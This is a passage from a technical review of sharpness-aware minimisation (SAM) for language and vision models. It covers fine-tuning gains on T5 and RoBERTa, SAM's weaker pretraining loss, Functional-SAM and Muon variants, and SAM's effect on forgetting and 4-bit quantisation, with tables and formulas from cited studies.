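In both Baek's account and that of Springer and colleagues, SAM keeps well-fitted examples from dropping out of the update. When some labels are wrong, the well-fitted examples are mostly the correctly labelled ones, so their continued influence holds back memorisation of the wrong labels. With redundant features, the network can still learn the hard feature from an example it already classifies by the easy one.

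Repeating late-learned examples may help on clean data, but it is not a safe substitute for SAM when the labels are unreliable. In a badly labelled dataset, many of those examples are mislabelled, and repeating them would reinforce the errors.

These accounts concern what a network learns earlier in training, so none of them explains why switching to SAM late works on clean data. Balanced features should also help when test images come from unfamiliar surroundings, and Springer and colleagues report gains on DomainBed, a collection of such tests. But Cha and colleagues found SAM less accurate than ordinary training on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

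## Language models: fine-tuning and pretraining

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning then usually adapts it to narrower tasks using far fewer examples. SAM has raised scores in most fine-tuning tests, where a model passes over a small dataset many times and can overfit it. In pretraining, ordinary SAM has given a slightly worse loss than AdamW while using twice the computation.

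### Fine-tuning T5

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, used SAM to fine-tune T5, a family of Google models that treat every task as turning one text into another. They used Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory, as the base optimiser. They computed the perturbation from only a quarter of each batch, so SAM made training about 25% slower instead of doubling the time.

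GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks. The version of Natural Questions used here consists of factual questions without a text that contains the answer, and the score is the percentage of exact matches. Each cell gives the score without SAM, then with it.

| Model | SuperGLUE | GLUE | Natural Questions | SuperGLUE, 5% of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million weights) | 67.7 → 68.4 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 12.4 → 13.1 | 50.2 → 51.9 |
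| Base (250 million) | 75.3 → 78.5 | 84.7 → 85.1 | 18.1 → 20.6 | 52.9 → 56.7 |
| Large (800 million) | 84.3 → 84.6 | 86.2 → 88.3 | 22.3 → 25.0 | 62.8 → 64.3 |
| XL (3 billion) | 87.2 → 89.1 | 89.9 → 90.2 | 27.5 → 28.8 | 75.9 → 77.0 |

SAM performed better in all sixteen comparisons, and its gains did not shrink as the models grew. The gains were similar when Bahri and colleagues trained on each question-answering dataset separately, so they do not depend on learning several tasks at once. A multilingual version of T5 gained less, between 0.3 and 0.9 points on questions in nine languages.

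With 5% of the SuperGLUE training data, the gain was larger for three of the four models. On question answering, gains were larger with less data only in relative terms. On Natural Questions, the Base model gained 0.8 points (17%) with 5% of the data and 2.5 points (14%) with all of it. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the XL model lost 0.8 points with 5% of the data.

The individual gains are uncertain because Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the best checkpoint for each task. Nearly two thirds of the XL model's gain on SuperGLUE comes from two tasks with very small evaluation sets. On one, accuracy rose from 96.4% to 100%, a difference of two examples out of 56, and on the other the model got five more examples right out of 104. The consistency of the gains across models and tasks is better evidence than any single score.

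The radius mattered less than it often does for image classifiers. For the Base model, every value from 0.02 to 0.4 gave a SuperGLUE score between 76.6 and 78.5, compared with 75.3 without SAM. But all of these scores are compared with a single baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, every radius would look good.

### Conflicting results for RoBERTa

RoBERTa is an older language model with about 125 million weights. In the 42-task benchmark, SAM beat weight averaging on all eight RoBERTa tasks. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gain, with an average GLUE score of 86.92 for SAM and 86.04 for AdamW. The gain was 2.9 points on RTE, which has a small training set, but only 0.03 on MNLI and 0.2 on QQP, which have the largest training sets. This again suggests that SAM helps most when data are scarce.

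Their own method, SL-SAM, perturbs and updates only some of the layers at each step. It picks these layers at random, favouring those with large recent gradients, and freezes the rest. On GLUE, it scored 86.78 while computing gradients for about 22% of the weights in each of the two passes. That is 44% of the weight gradients in an AdamW step, but the saving in time is much smaller, because the model must still compute its output twice and pass gradients back through frozen layers. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer, an epoch took 119 seconds with AdamW, 198 with SL-SAM and 231 with SAM.

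They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, for one epoch on a dataset of reasoning problems. The average score over eight test sets was 59.04 with AdamW, 59.29 with SAM and 59.36 with SL-SAM. These differences are too small to rank the methods without repeated runs, but SL-SAM took 21% less time than SAM.

Mastromichalakis (2026), in *Temperon*, got a different result with RoBERTa. Over five seeds, SAM with a radius of 0.05 scored below AdamW on all four GLUE tasks he tested, averaging 79.5 against 80.5. Radii of 0.02 and 0.01 removed the deficit but produced no gain. Cheng and colleagues had used 0.01, so the radius alone cannot explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement may be chance. RTE's evaluation set has only 277 examples, and Mastromichalakis put the noise on that task at 1.8 points, so a 2.9-point gain there is weak evidence.

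Limiting SAM to the last 30% of fine-tuning was safer. With a radius of 0.05, the average was 80.9, and training took 28% longer than with AdamW alone, compared with 97% longer when SAM was used throughout. Someone trying SAM on a small language dataset can therefore start by using it only late in fine-tuning, with a small radius, and compare the results with ordinary fine-tuning over several seeds.

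### Worse loss in pretraining

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) pretrained transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, and measured the average cross-entropy per token on held-out text. After the same number of steps, SAM had a higher loss than AdamW for every model from 2 million to 118 million weights, usually by 0.01 or 0.02, even though it used twice the computation. The best radius for SAM was typically 0.1, the smallest they tried, and the loss rose quickly above that. Since SAM with a radius of zero is AdamW, the best radius was in effect zero.

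One possible reason is that pretraining leaves little overfitting for SAM to correct. No batch appeared twice in these runs, so the training loss already measured performance on new text. Singh and colleagues therefore expect more benefit from sharpness-aware training when a corpus is noisy or parts of it repeat.

A test by Mastromichalakis suggests that overfitting alone does not decide whether ordinary SAM helps a language model. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, for 20 passes over 20 million tokens. The validation loss was worse with SAM (5.20) than without it (5.01). This was one run with one seed, but the difference is large.

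### Logit and functional sharpness

Singh and colleagues traced the problem to the way SAM reduces the gradient norm. To first order, SAM adds ρHg/‖g‖ to the plain gradient g, where H is the Hessian. They split this correction into two parts, much as Baek and colleagues had done in their analysis of wrong labels.

Let f be the model's logits for one prediction and J their Jacobian. Let p be the predicted probabilities, and let y be a vector with a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

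g = Jᵀ (p − y)

A change in the weights alters both J and p. Differentiating the product therefore gives a Hessian with two terms:

H = Jᵀ S J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²fₖ, where S = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Multiplying each term by ρg/‖g‖ gives the two parts of SAM's correction. The logit part comes from the first term and reflects the change in the probabilities while J stays fixed. The functional part comes from the second term and reflects the change in J, so it depends on how strongly the network curves as a function of its weights.

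The matrix S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and it can shrink without the model improving. With two possible tokens, every entry of S is p(1 − p) or its negative, where p is now the probability of the favoured token. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 24 times smaller.

Suppose the favoured token comes next 60% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, and a model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.85. The overconfident model has 96% less curvature but nearly three times the loss. Singh and colleagues call such a reduction in sharpness spurious. The risk is probably greater for text than for photographs, because most photographs in a classification dataset have one right label, while a sentence can continue in many ways.

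Singh and colleagues then measured the logit and functional parts during ordinary AdamW training. In vision transformers, the logit part began near zero but soon became comparable to the functional part. In language models, the logit part dominated after the first few steps. The number of possible outputs does not explain this difference, since the image datasets included some with many thousands of classes. The two parts also tended to partly oppose each other, so a correction dominated by the logit part can work against functional flatness.

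These measurements show that SAM acts differently on language models, but not that it makes them overconfident. The two-token example gives a reason to doubt that it does. SAM penalises the gradient of a whole batch, and over many such predictions the average of p − y is 0 at p = 0.6 and 0.39 at p = 0.99. Overconfidence would therefore lower the curvature but raise the gradient norm. A direct test would compare the confidence of models trained with and without SAM.

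The account must also be consistent with the gains in fine-tuning, where T5 chooses among just as many tokens. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. Most fine-tuning tasks also have a fixed correct answer, so a confident prediction is more often right than in pretraining.

### Functional-SAM and preconditioned SAM

If the logit part does the harm, removing it should help. The SAM gradient evaluates both factors at the perturbed weights w + ε̂, while Functional-SAM takes the probabilities from the original weights:

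SAM: J(w + ε̂)ᵀ [p(w + ε̂) − y]

Functional-SAM: J(w + ε̂)ᵀ [p(w) − y]

The first pass stores the errors p(w) − y, and the second pass backpropagates them through the perturbed network. Each step takes as much computation as a SAM step. Baek and colleagues had tested the same Jacobian-only perturbation on image classifiers.

Preconditioned SAM changes the perturbation instead:

ε = ρ M⁻¹ g / ‖g‖

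Here M contains each weight's running gradient size, which AdamW already uses to divide its updates. Dividing by M makes weights with large gradients move less than in ordinary SAM. Gradients tend to line up with the steepest directions of JᵀSJ, which enlarges the logit part. Dividing by M should weaken this alignment.

Preconditioning SAM and switching to Functional-SAM each lowered the loss in a model with 2 million weights. The loss was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.89 with preconditioned SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with both changes. Singh and colleagues found that the loss varied between seeds at around the fourth decimal place, so even these small differences are reliable. They then tested larger models, first for a fixed 10,000 steps (about 1.3 billion tokens) and then with about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently.

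| Weights and training length | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million, 10,000 steps | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| 42.5 million, 10,000 steps | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million, 10,000 steps | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 billion, 10,000 steps | 3.08 | failed | failed | 3.05 |
| 23.9 million, 20 tokens per weight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
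| 42.5 million, 20 tokens per weight | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million, 20 tokens per weight | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion, 20 tokens per weight | 2.63 | failed | failed | 2.61 |

The combined method had the lowest loss in every row. In the billion-weight runs, SAM and preconditioned SAM became numerically unstable. Raising the radius gradually from zero fixed this in the 10,000-step runs. SAM then reached a loss of 3.08, the same as AdamW, and preconditioned SAM reached 3.07. The combined method did not need this warmup.

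All of these comparisons are at equal steps, so every SAM variant used about twice as much computation as AdamW. The table gives a rough idea of what AdamW could do with the same amount. For the largest model, training on 20 tokens per weight (about 24 billion tokens) took 18 times as many tokens as the 10,000-step run and lowered AdamW's loss by a further 0.45, or about 0.1 per doubling on average. Later doublings help less than earlier ones, but one more would probably still lower the loss by more than the 0.02 gained from the combined method. Functional-SAM fixes SAM's failure at equal steps, but it is not yet a better use of pretraining computation than training longer with AdamW.

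Curvature measurements support the distinction between useful and spurious flatness. For the 23.9-million-weight model, trained with 20 tokens per weight, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 10.6 with AdamW, 2.7 with SAM and 6.2 with the combined method. SAM had the flattest solution by this measure but the worst loss. The combined method had the lowest Hessian trace, at 2,687 compared with 3,325 for SAM. But for the 117.9-million-weight model, SAM had the lowest trace as well, so neither measure is a reliable way to identify the better model.

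### Combining SAM with Muon

Several laboratories now pretrain language models with Muon instead of AdamW. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix, keeps a running average of the matrix's gradients and sets all the non-zero singular values of that average to 1 before taking a step. The singular values measure how strongly an update acts in different directions, so making them equal prevents any single direction from dominating.

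Ordinary SAM adds very little to Muon in pretraining. Mastromichalakis trained GPT-2 on 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text and got a validation loss of 3.318 with Muon alone. Using SAM throughout lowered the loss to 3.310 but took 73% more time. Using it only for the last 30% of steps lowered the loss to 3.305 and took 23% more time, though the difference between the two SAM runs is within the noise he measured. At equal training time, late SAM had a loss about 0.06 lower than full-time SAM, a much larger difference than either's gain over Muon alone. These results come from a single seed.

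In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) asked whether the perturbation should match the optimiser, which is also the idea behind preconditioned SAM. Their spectral version of SAM applies Muon's operation to the gradient before the uphill move, so each layer's perturbation is equally strong in all its directions. They tested it on ImageNet with three seeds per method.

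| ImageNet accuracy | No SAM | Ordinary SAM | Spectral SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 with AdamW | 74.26% | 79.17% | 78.71% |
| ViT-S/16 with Muon | 74.95% | 79.97% | 80.23% |
| ResNet-50 with SGD | 77.35% | 77.99% | 77.77% |
| ResNet-50 with Muon | 77.05% | 77.84% | 78.55% |

For the vision transformer, ordinary SAM gained about 5 points with either optimiser, so Muon does not make SAM redundant. Spectral SAM did better than ordinary SAM with Muon and worse with the other optimisers, which supports matching the SAM variant to the optimiser. Zhong and colleagues compared methods over the same number of epochs rather than the same training time, and tested only image classifiers.

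Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, tried spectral SAM on language models. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million weights, from the released weights on educational web text. They also developed two perturbations of their own:

- FP-SOMA subtracts part of the running average from the current gradient before applying Muon's operation. What remains is mostly the noise of the current mini-batch. It needs two gradients per step.
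- SOMA does the same with the previous step's gradient and the average that Muon already stores, so it needs only one new gradient per step.

On GPT-2, an epoch took 3% longer with SOMA than with Muon, while spectral SAM and FP-SOMA took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long.

### Perplexity after 4-bit rounding

Developers also have reasons beyond pretraining loss to want a flat solution, because they later fine-tune and compress their models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that the loss around SAM-pretrained models is flatter in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. Geetika and colleagues tested compression by storing the weight matrices inside the transformer blocks with 4 bits per weight, rounding each weight to a nearby value. The layers that convert tokens into vectors and back stayed at full precision. The table gives perplexity (e raised to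 the average loss per token) on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2, full precision | GPT-2, 4-bit | Rise | Pythia, full precision | Pythia, 4-bit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 22.96 | 23.87 | 3.98% | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| Muon with spectral SAM | 23.09 | 23.87 | 3.38% | 33.65 | 37.22 | 10.61% |
| FP-SOMA | 23.07 | 23.86 | 3.42% | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% |
| SOMA | 22.95 | 23.86 | 3.96% | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55% |
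| AdamW | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.55% | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% |
| AdamW with SAM | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.58% | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% |
| SGD | 24.17 | 25.25 | 4.46% | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 24.17 | 25.27 | 4.53% | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56% |

At full precision, none of the perturbations meaningfully improved results with Muon, and the two that double the gradient computations made GPT-2 slightly worse. Spectral SAM's advantage on ImageNet therefore did not carry over to these language models.

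On GPT-2, Spectral SAM and FP-SOMA showed smaller percentage rises in perplexity than Muon only because they began with a higher perplexity. All three had the same perplexity after rounding, so the compressed models were no better. On Pythia, FP-SOMA lowered the 4-bit perplexity from 37.28 to 37.08, a drop of about twice the variation between runs. SOMA's improvement of 0.07 was within that variation.

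On Pythia, SAM lowered AdamW's perplexity from 34.03 to 33.80 before rounding and from 37.81 to 37.34 after it. This differs from the C4 results, perhaps because the Pythia runs started from trained weights. Switching from AdamW to Muon helped slightly more, without the second gradient computation that SAM needs.

Reusing Muon's running average as the perturbation also avoids the second gradient, but the published results conflict. Geetika and colleagues, like Becker and colleagues before them, moved the weights along the negative of the average, which is roughly the direction the optimiser is heading, and Pythia's full-precision perplexity rose from 33.60 to 35.11. Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, moved the weights the opposite way, uphill along the average gradient, and reported a lower validation loss than Muon for a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on web text. The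 two experiments also differ in model, data and starting weights, so they do not isolate the effect of the direction.

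## Forgetting and compression after pretraining

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model or rounding its weights to fewer bits can damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call the damage from fine-tuning catastrophic forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that a flatter base model kept more of its abilities in most of their experiments, even if it started out no better. Higher learning rates and shorter decay phases also helped, and neither needs the second gradient computation that sharpness-aware minimisation does.

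### Distance and curvature

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of a base model by a small amount Δ. After long pretraining the gradient is small, so the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, as it does near a minimum. Writing κ for the curvature in the direction of the change gives

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Forgetting is therefore about half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. The earlier two-weight loss, (10x² + y²)/2, shows how much each factor matters when the weights start at the minimum:

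| Direction of the change | Curvature κ | Rise in loss at distance 0.1 | Rise in loss at distance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along y (gentle) | 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Diagonal | 5.5 | 0.0275 | 0.11 |
| Along x (steep) | 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

During pretraining, nobody knows which direction fine-tuning will take, so no method can reduce κ directly. Watts and colleagues used small batches, where they expected SAM to lower a quantity close to the trace of the Hessian. A lower trace means less curvature on average across all directions, but not necessarily along the fine-tuning direction. The approximation can also fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far.

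Fine-tuning that barely changes a model's weights causes little forgetting but also little learning. Each base model was therefore fine-tuned with many learning rates, and forgetting was compared between models that had reached the same loss on the new task. The learning-forgetting trade-off is the set of best available combinations of new-task loss and pretraining loss.

### Small models trained on many tokens

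The controlled experiments used models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights, built like OLMo, a family of open language models. Watts and colleagues pretrained them on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens of web text, with AdamW alone or with SAM at a radius of 0.05. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets: StarCoder (program code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (following instructions) and MusicPile (music). They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text.

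The largest reported difference comes from the 60-million-weight model after 192 billion tokens. When fine-tuning on StarCoder had brought both versions to the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 for the AdamW model (a 65% rise in perplexity) and 0.1 for the SAM model (11%). SAM also gave the better trade-off on the other four datasets, although its base models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss. The gain was smallest on Tülu-3, perhaps because its text is closest to the pretraining data.

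This model was trained on 3,200 tokens per weight, 160 times the usual compute-efficient ratio of 20. Developers do train some small models for this long. SmolLM3, for instance, has 3 billion weights and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. But SAM's advantage on StarCoder widened as the token budget grew from 12 billion to 192 billion, so a model trained on fewer tokens should gain less. At 800 tokens per weight, the advantage was larger for the two bigger models than for the smallest.

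### Overtraining and slower learning

AdamW models became easier to damage as pretraining went on. This matches an earlier finding that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it scored about 3% lower than the earlier one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on the science questions of ARC.

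Random noise had the same effect as fine-tuning. In models of 15 to 90 million weights, adding a fixed amount of noise to the weights raised perplexity more the longer pretraining had lasted. At first the base model's improvement outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond some point further pretraining made the model with added noise worse. Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far fewer tokens per weight than in the 1-billion model. Springer, Goyal and Raghunathan worked on both this study and the one with SAM. *EvoLM* (2025), an independent study, found that extending pretraining of 1-billion-weight models from 20 billion to 320 billion tokens brought diminishing returns after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and possibly some harm.

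SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. For each checkpoint, they found the least forgetting possible while still reaching a set fine-tuning loss. Matching the pretraining loss tests whether SAM only learns more slowly, in which case a SAM model would resemble an AdamW model from earlier in training, before overtraining made it fragile. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss approached 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving in the same range.

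This control does not equalise computation. On those three datasets, though, giving AdamW more steps would probably have increased its forgetting, so SAM's extra computation is unlikely to explain its advantage.

Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting, penalises changes during fine-tuning to the weights that mattered most for the old task. With this penalty, SAM models still had a better trade-off than AdamW models on StarCoder and MusicPile.

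### Testing the curvature explanation

Watts and colleagues compared the loss predicted by ½ΔᵀHΔ with the loss they measured after fine-tuning the 60-million-weight models on StarCoder. The prediction was usually too high, so it served as a rough upper limit. It was close for models pretrained on few tokens and for low fine-tuning learning rates, but far too high when either the token count or the learning rate was large.

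They also measured κ, which rose with the number of pretraining tokens, but it rose more slowly with SAM and was lower at every token budget. This supports the idea that flatness along the fine-tuning direction protects the model. They also conclude that the benefit comes from flatness and not from the weights moving less during fine-tuning, but measuring κ alone cannot establish this because forgetting also depends on how far the weights move. The formula is least accurate for AdamW models pretrained on many tokens, where SAM's advantage is greatest, so curvature does not predict how much less SAM forgets.

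### Rounding weights to 4 bits

The same approximation applies to 4-bit rounding, with the rounding errors as Δ. If the permitted values are evenly spaced at a distance s, the errors lie between −s/2 and s/2 and their mean square is s²/12. For independent errors, the average rise in loss is then

½ × (s²/12) × trace(H) = s² trace(H) / 24

Removing one bit doubles s and so quadruples the damage. Halving the trace is therefore worth about half a bit per weight.

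In 60-million-weight models trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 without SAM and by 0.08 with it. At the largest token budgets, where rounding hurt AdamW models most, SAM cut the rise by a factor of two to three. By the formula, this reduction is equivalent to an extra half to four fifths of a bit per weight. SAM models also tolerated random noise better.

Flatness does not guarantee that a model survives rounding. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports a model that collapsed at 4 bits even though its largest Hessian eigenvalue was close to zero. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the damage depends on the sum of all the curvatures, not just the largest. Another is that one unusually large weight can stretch the range of permitted values and so increase s for its neighbours. SAM also did not help much in Geetika and colleagues' experiments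 with Muon, where the 4-bit models were equally good or only slightly better.

Changing the network design can also make the loss flatter. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) compared a standard GPT with a version that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. When random noise was added to all the weights, the standard model's loss rose 3.5 times as fast as the fixed-length version's. This difference is larger than the one SAM made when weights were rounded, although the two experiments used different models and different disturbances.

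### The OLMo-2-1B experiment

To test SAM on a larger model, Watts and colleagues continued training OLMo-2-1B after its first 4 trillion tokens, using another 50 billion tokens while decaying the learning rate. One run followed the original OLMo recipe with AdamW, and the other added only SAM. The average score on ten benchmarks was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM.

They fine-tuned both models on four datasets and compared the drop in the average score at equal fine-tuning loss. They measured both drops from 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% on MetaMath (mathematics), 22% on StackMathQA and 35% on Tülu-3. In the results section, they describe the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but they contradict this in the conclusion, where they write that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The lack of improvement is surprising because MusicPile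 was among the datasets with the largest gains in the small models.

After 4-bit rounding, the SAM model lost 40% less of its benchmark score. Most of this difference comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems:

| Score | AdamW | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Mean of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
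| Mean of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

Without GSM8K, the reduction is 17% instead of 40%, again measured from the AdamW score before rounding. The GSM8K result may well be real, since a solution takes several steps and one error can make the answer wrong. But each method was trained only once, so the drop from 44.0 to 21.6 could be peculiar to that AdamW model. Repeating the experiment with other seeds or other rounding methods would settle this. Unlike some others, the rounding method used here, from the bitsandbytes library, does not use sample data to correct its errors.

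### Higher learning rates and less decay

Because the learning rate limits curvature, a higher rate should produce a flatter model, and a shorter decay phase should leave less time for curvature to rise. Watts and colleagues tested both ideas on the 60-million-weight model, trained with AdamW on 192 billion tokens.

A higher learning rate and a shorter decay phase both improved the trade-off. A learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the trade-off on StarCoder kept improving up to 0.003, the highest rate tested. That rate also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding. Higher learning rates also lowered κ, as SAM did. A decay phase lasting 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, while 5%, the shortest tested, gave the best trade-off.

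Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed learning rate decay altogether. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and then fine-tuned them to follow instructions, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares the constant learning rate with the best schedule that included decay. Mid-training is an extra stage of pretraining on selected data.

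| Model and training | Change in loss before fine-tuning | Change in average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

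In every row, the model without decay was worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The gains are modest but consistent, and they hold for a larger model than any in the SAM experiments. For the 1-billion-weight model, the Hessian trace was also two to three times as high with decay as without it. Across the schedules, a higher trace correlated with a lower score after fine-tuning (−0.71), although there were only seven schedules.

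These results raise the possibility that overtraining is partly an effect of learning-rate decay. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) followed public checkpoints of five language models and measured how much random noise in the weights changed their predictions. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, the two models with a long phase of constant learning rate, this sensitivity stayed flat during that phase and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, since the researchers did not train the models themselves.

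Quantisation error follows the same pattern. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that SmolLM3's error stayed nearly constant for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply during learning-rate decay. They then trained a 160-million-parameter model for different lengths, from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and the 4-bit error after decay was about the same for each.

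That seems to conflict with the SAM study, where damage to AdamW models grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Watts and colleagues chose the best rate for each token budget, so the 60-million-weight model trained at 0.001 for 12 billion tokens but at 0.0003 for 192 billion. The comparison between SAM and AdamW is still fair because they shared the same rate at each budget, but some of the growing fragility could come from the lower rates at larger budgets. Learning-rate decay is probably not the whole cause either, because Springer and colleagues decayed the rate to zero for all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), which mostly used a constant rate, found the fragility only when the weights in the main body of the network changed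 quickly.

Weight averaging is another option that takes little compute. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate. The average was worse than a model trained with learning-rate decay at full precision, but better after rounding to 3 bits. Developers already average checkpoints for other reasons. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is the mean of the last six checkpoints. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues found that stronger weight decay can also help, producing a base model that is worse at first but better after fine-tuning.

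Someone who only has the finished base model can reduce forgetting by lowering the fine-tuning learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights to the same training loss and found that lower rates preserved more of their general abilities. Doubling the step size roughly doubles the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss, so larger steps cause more forgetting for the same reduction in loss. The SAM experiments already account for this, because they let each base model use its best fine-tuning rate.

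### SAM in the last tenth of training

If fragility appears mainly during decay, SAM may be needed only then. Watts and colleagues trained the 60-million-weight model with AdamW for 90% of the run and added SAM for the decay phase. This kept much of the benefit of using SAM for the whole run, as switching to SAM late had done for image classifiers. Compared with an AdamW decay of the same length, the SAM decay improved both the trade-off on StarCoder and the 4-bit loss.

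SAM's second gradient doubles the computation for each step, so using SAM for a tenth of the steps adds about 10% to the total, compared with about 100% for using it throughout. For OLMo-2-1B, it added about 1.2%, because the SAM phase covered only 50 billion of roughly 4.05 trillion tokens.

It is unclear whether SAM adds anything to a well-chosen learning rate. Late SAM beat ordinary decay, but at a learning rate that Watts and colleagues had chosen to minimise pretraining loss. They say this choice favours AdamW, which is true for the quality of the base model, but it puts AdamW at a disadvantage on forgetting, which fell at higher rates. They did not compare SAM with AdamW at a higher rate or with a shorter decay. The effects of SAM and a higher learning rate plausibly overlap in part, since SAM at a fixed radius adds less as the learning rate rises in the stability analysis by Zhou and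 colleagues.

A useful test would raise AdamW's learning rate, or shorten its decay, until its base model performed as well as the SAM one, and then compare forgetting at equal computation. Late SAM might cause less forgetting in this test, because it keeps most of decay's benefit to the base model. OLMo-2-1B lost 0.3 benchmark points with SAM, while the models of Yano and colleagues, tested on different benchmarks, lost 1.7 points at 1 billion weights and 0.8 at 8 billion without decay. Until someone runs that test, a developer who releases only fine-tuned or compressed models has good reason to try the learning-rate changes first.

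## Where flatness and test error disagree

Flatness limits the damage from fine-tuning and rounding because both change the weights. Testing on new data does not change them, so the link between flatness and test error needs a separate argument. SAM was built on the assumption that this link exists, but counterexamples and large comparisons of trained networks show that it often fails.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

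If the input to a ReLU unit grows tenfold, so does its output. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling can make a minimum almost arbitrarily sharp, which is a problem for most measures of flatness.

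One weight per layer is enough to see this. Let the network compute v × ReLU(ux), and train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1. For positive u, the squared error is

L(u, v) = (uv − 1)²

Si and Yun plotted SAM's drift on this function. Its minima lie on the curve uv = 1, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2(u² + v²).

| Weights (u, v) | Prediction for input 3 | Largest eigenvalue | Highest loss within a radius of 0.05 |
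|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 3 | 200 | 0.25 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error on any dataset, but one is fifty times as sharp as the other. SAM's drift along the curve uv = 1 therefore lowers the curvature without changing any predictions.

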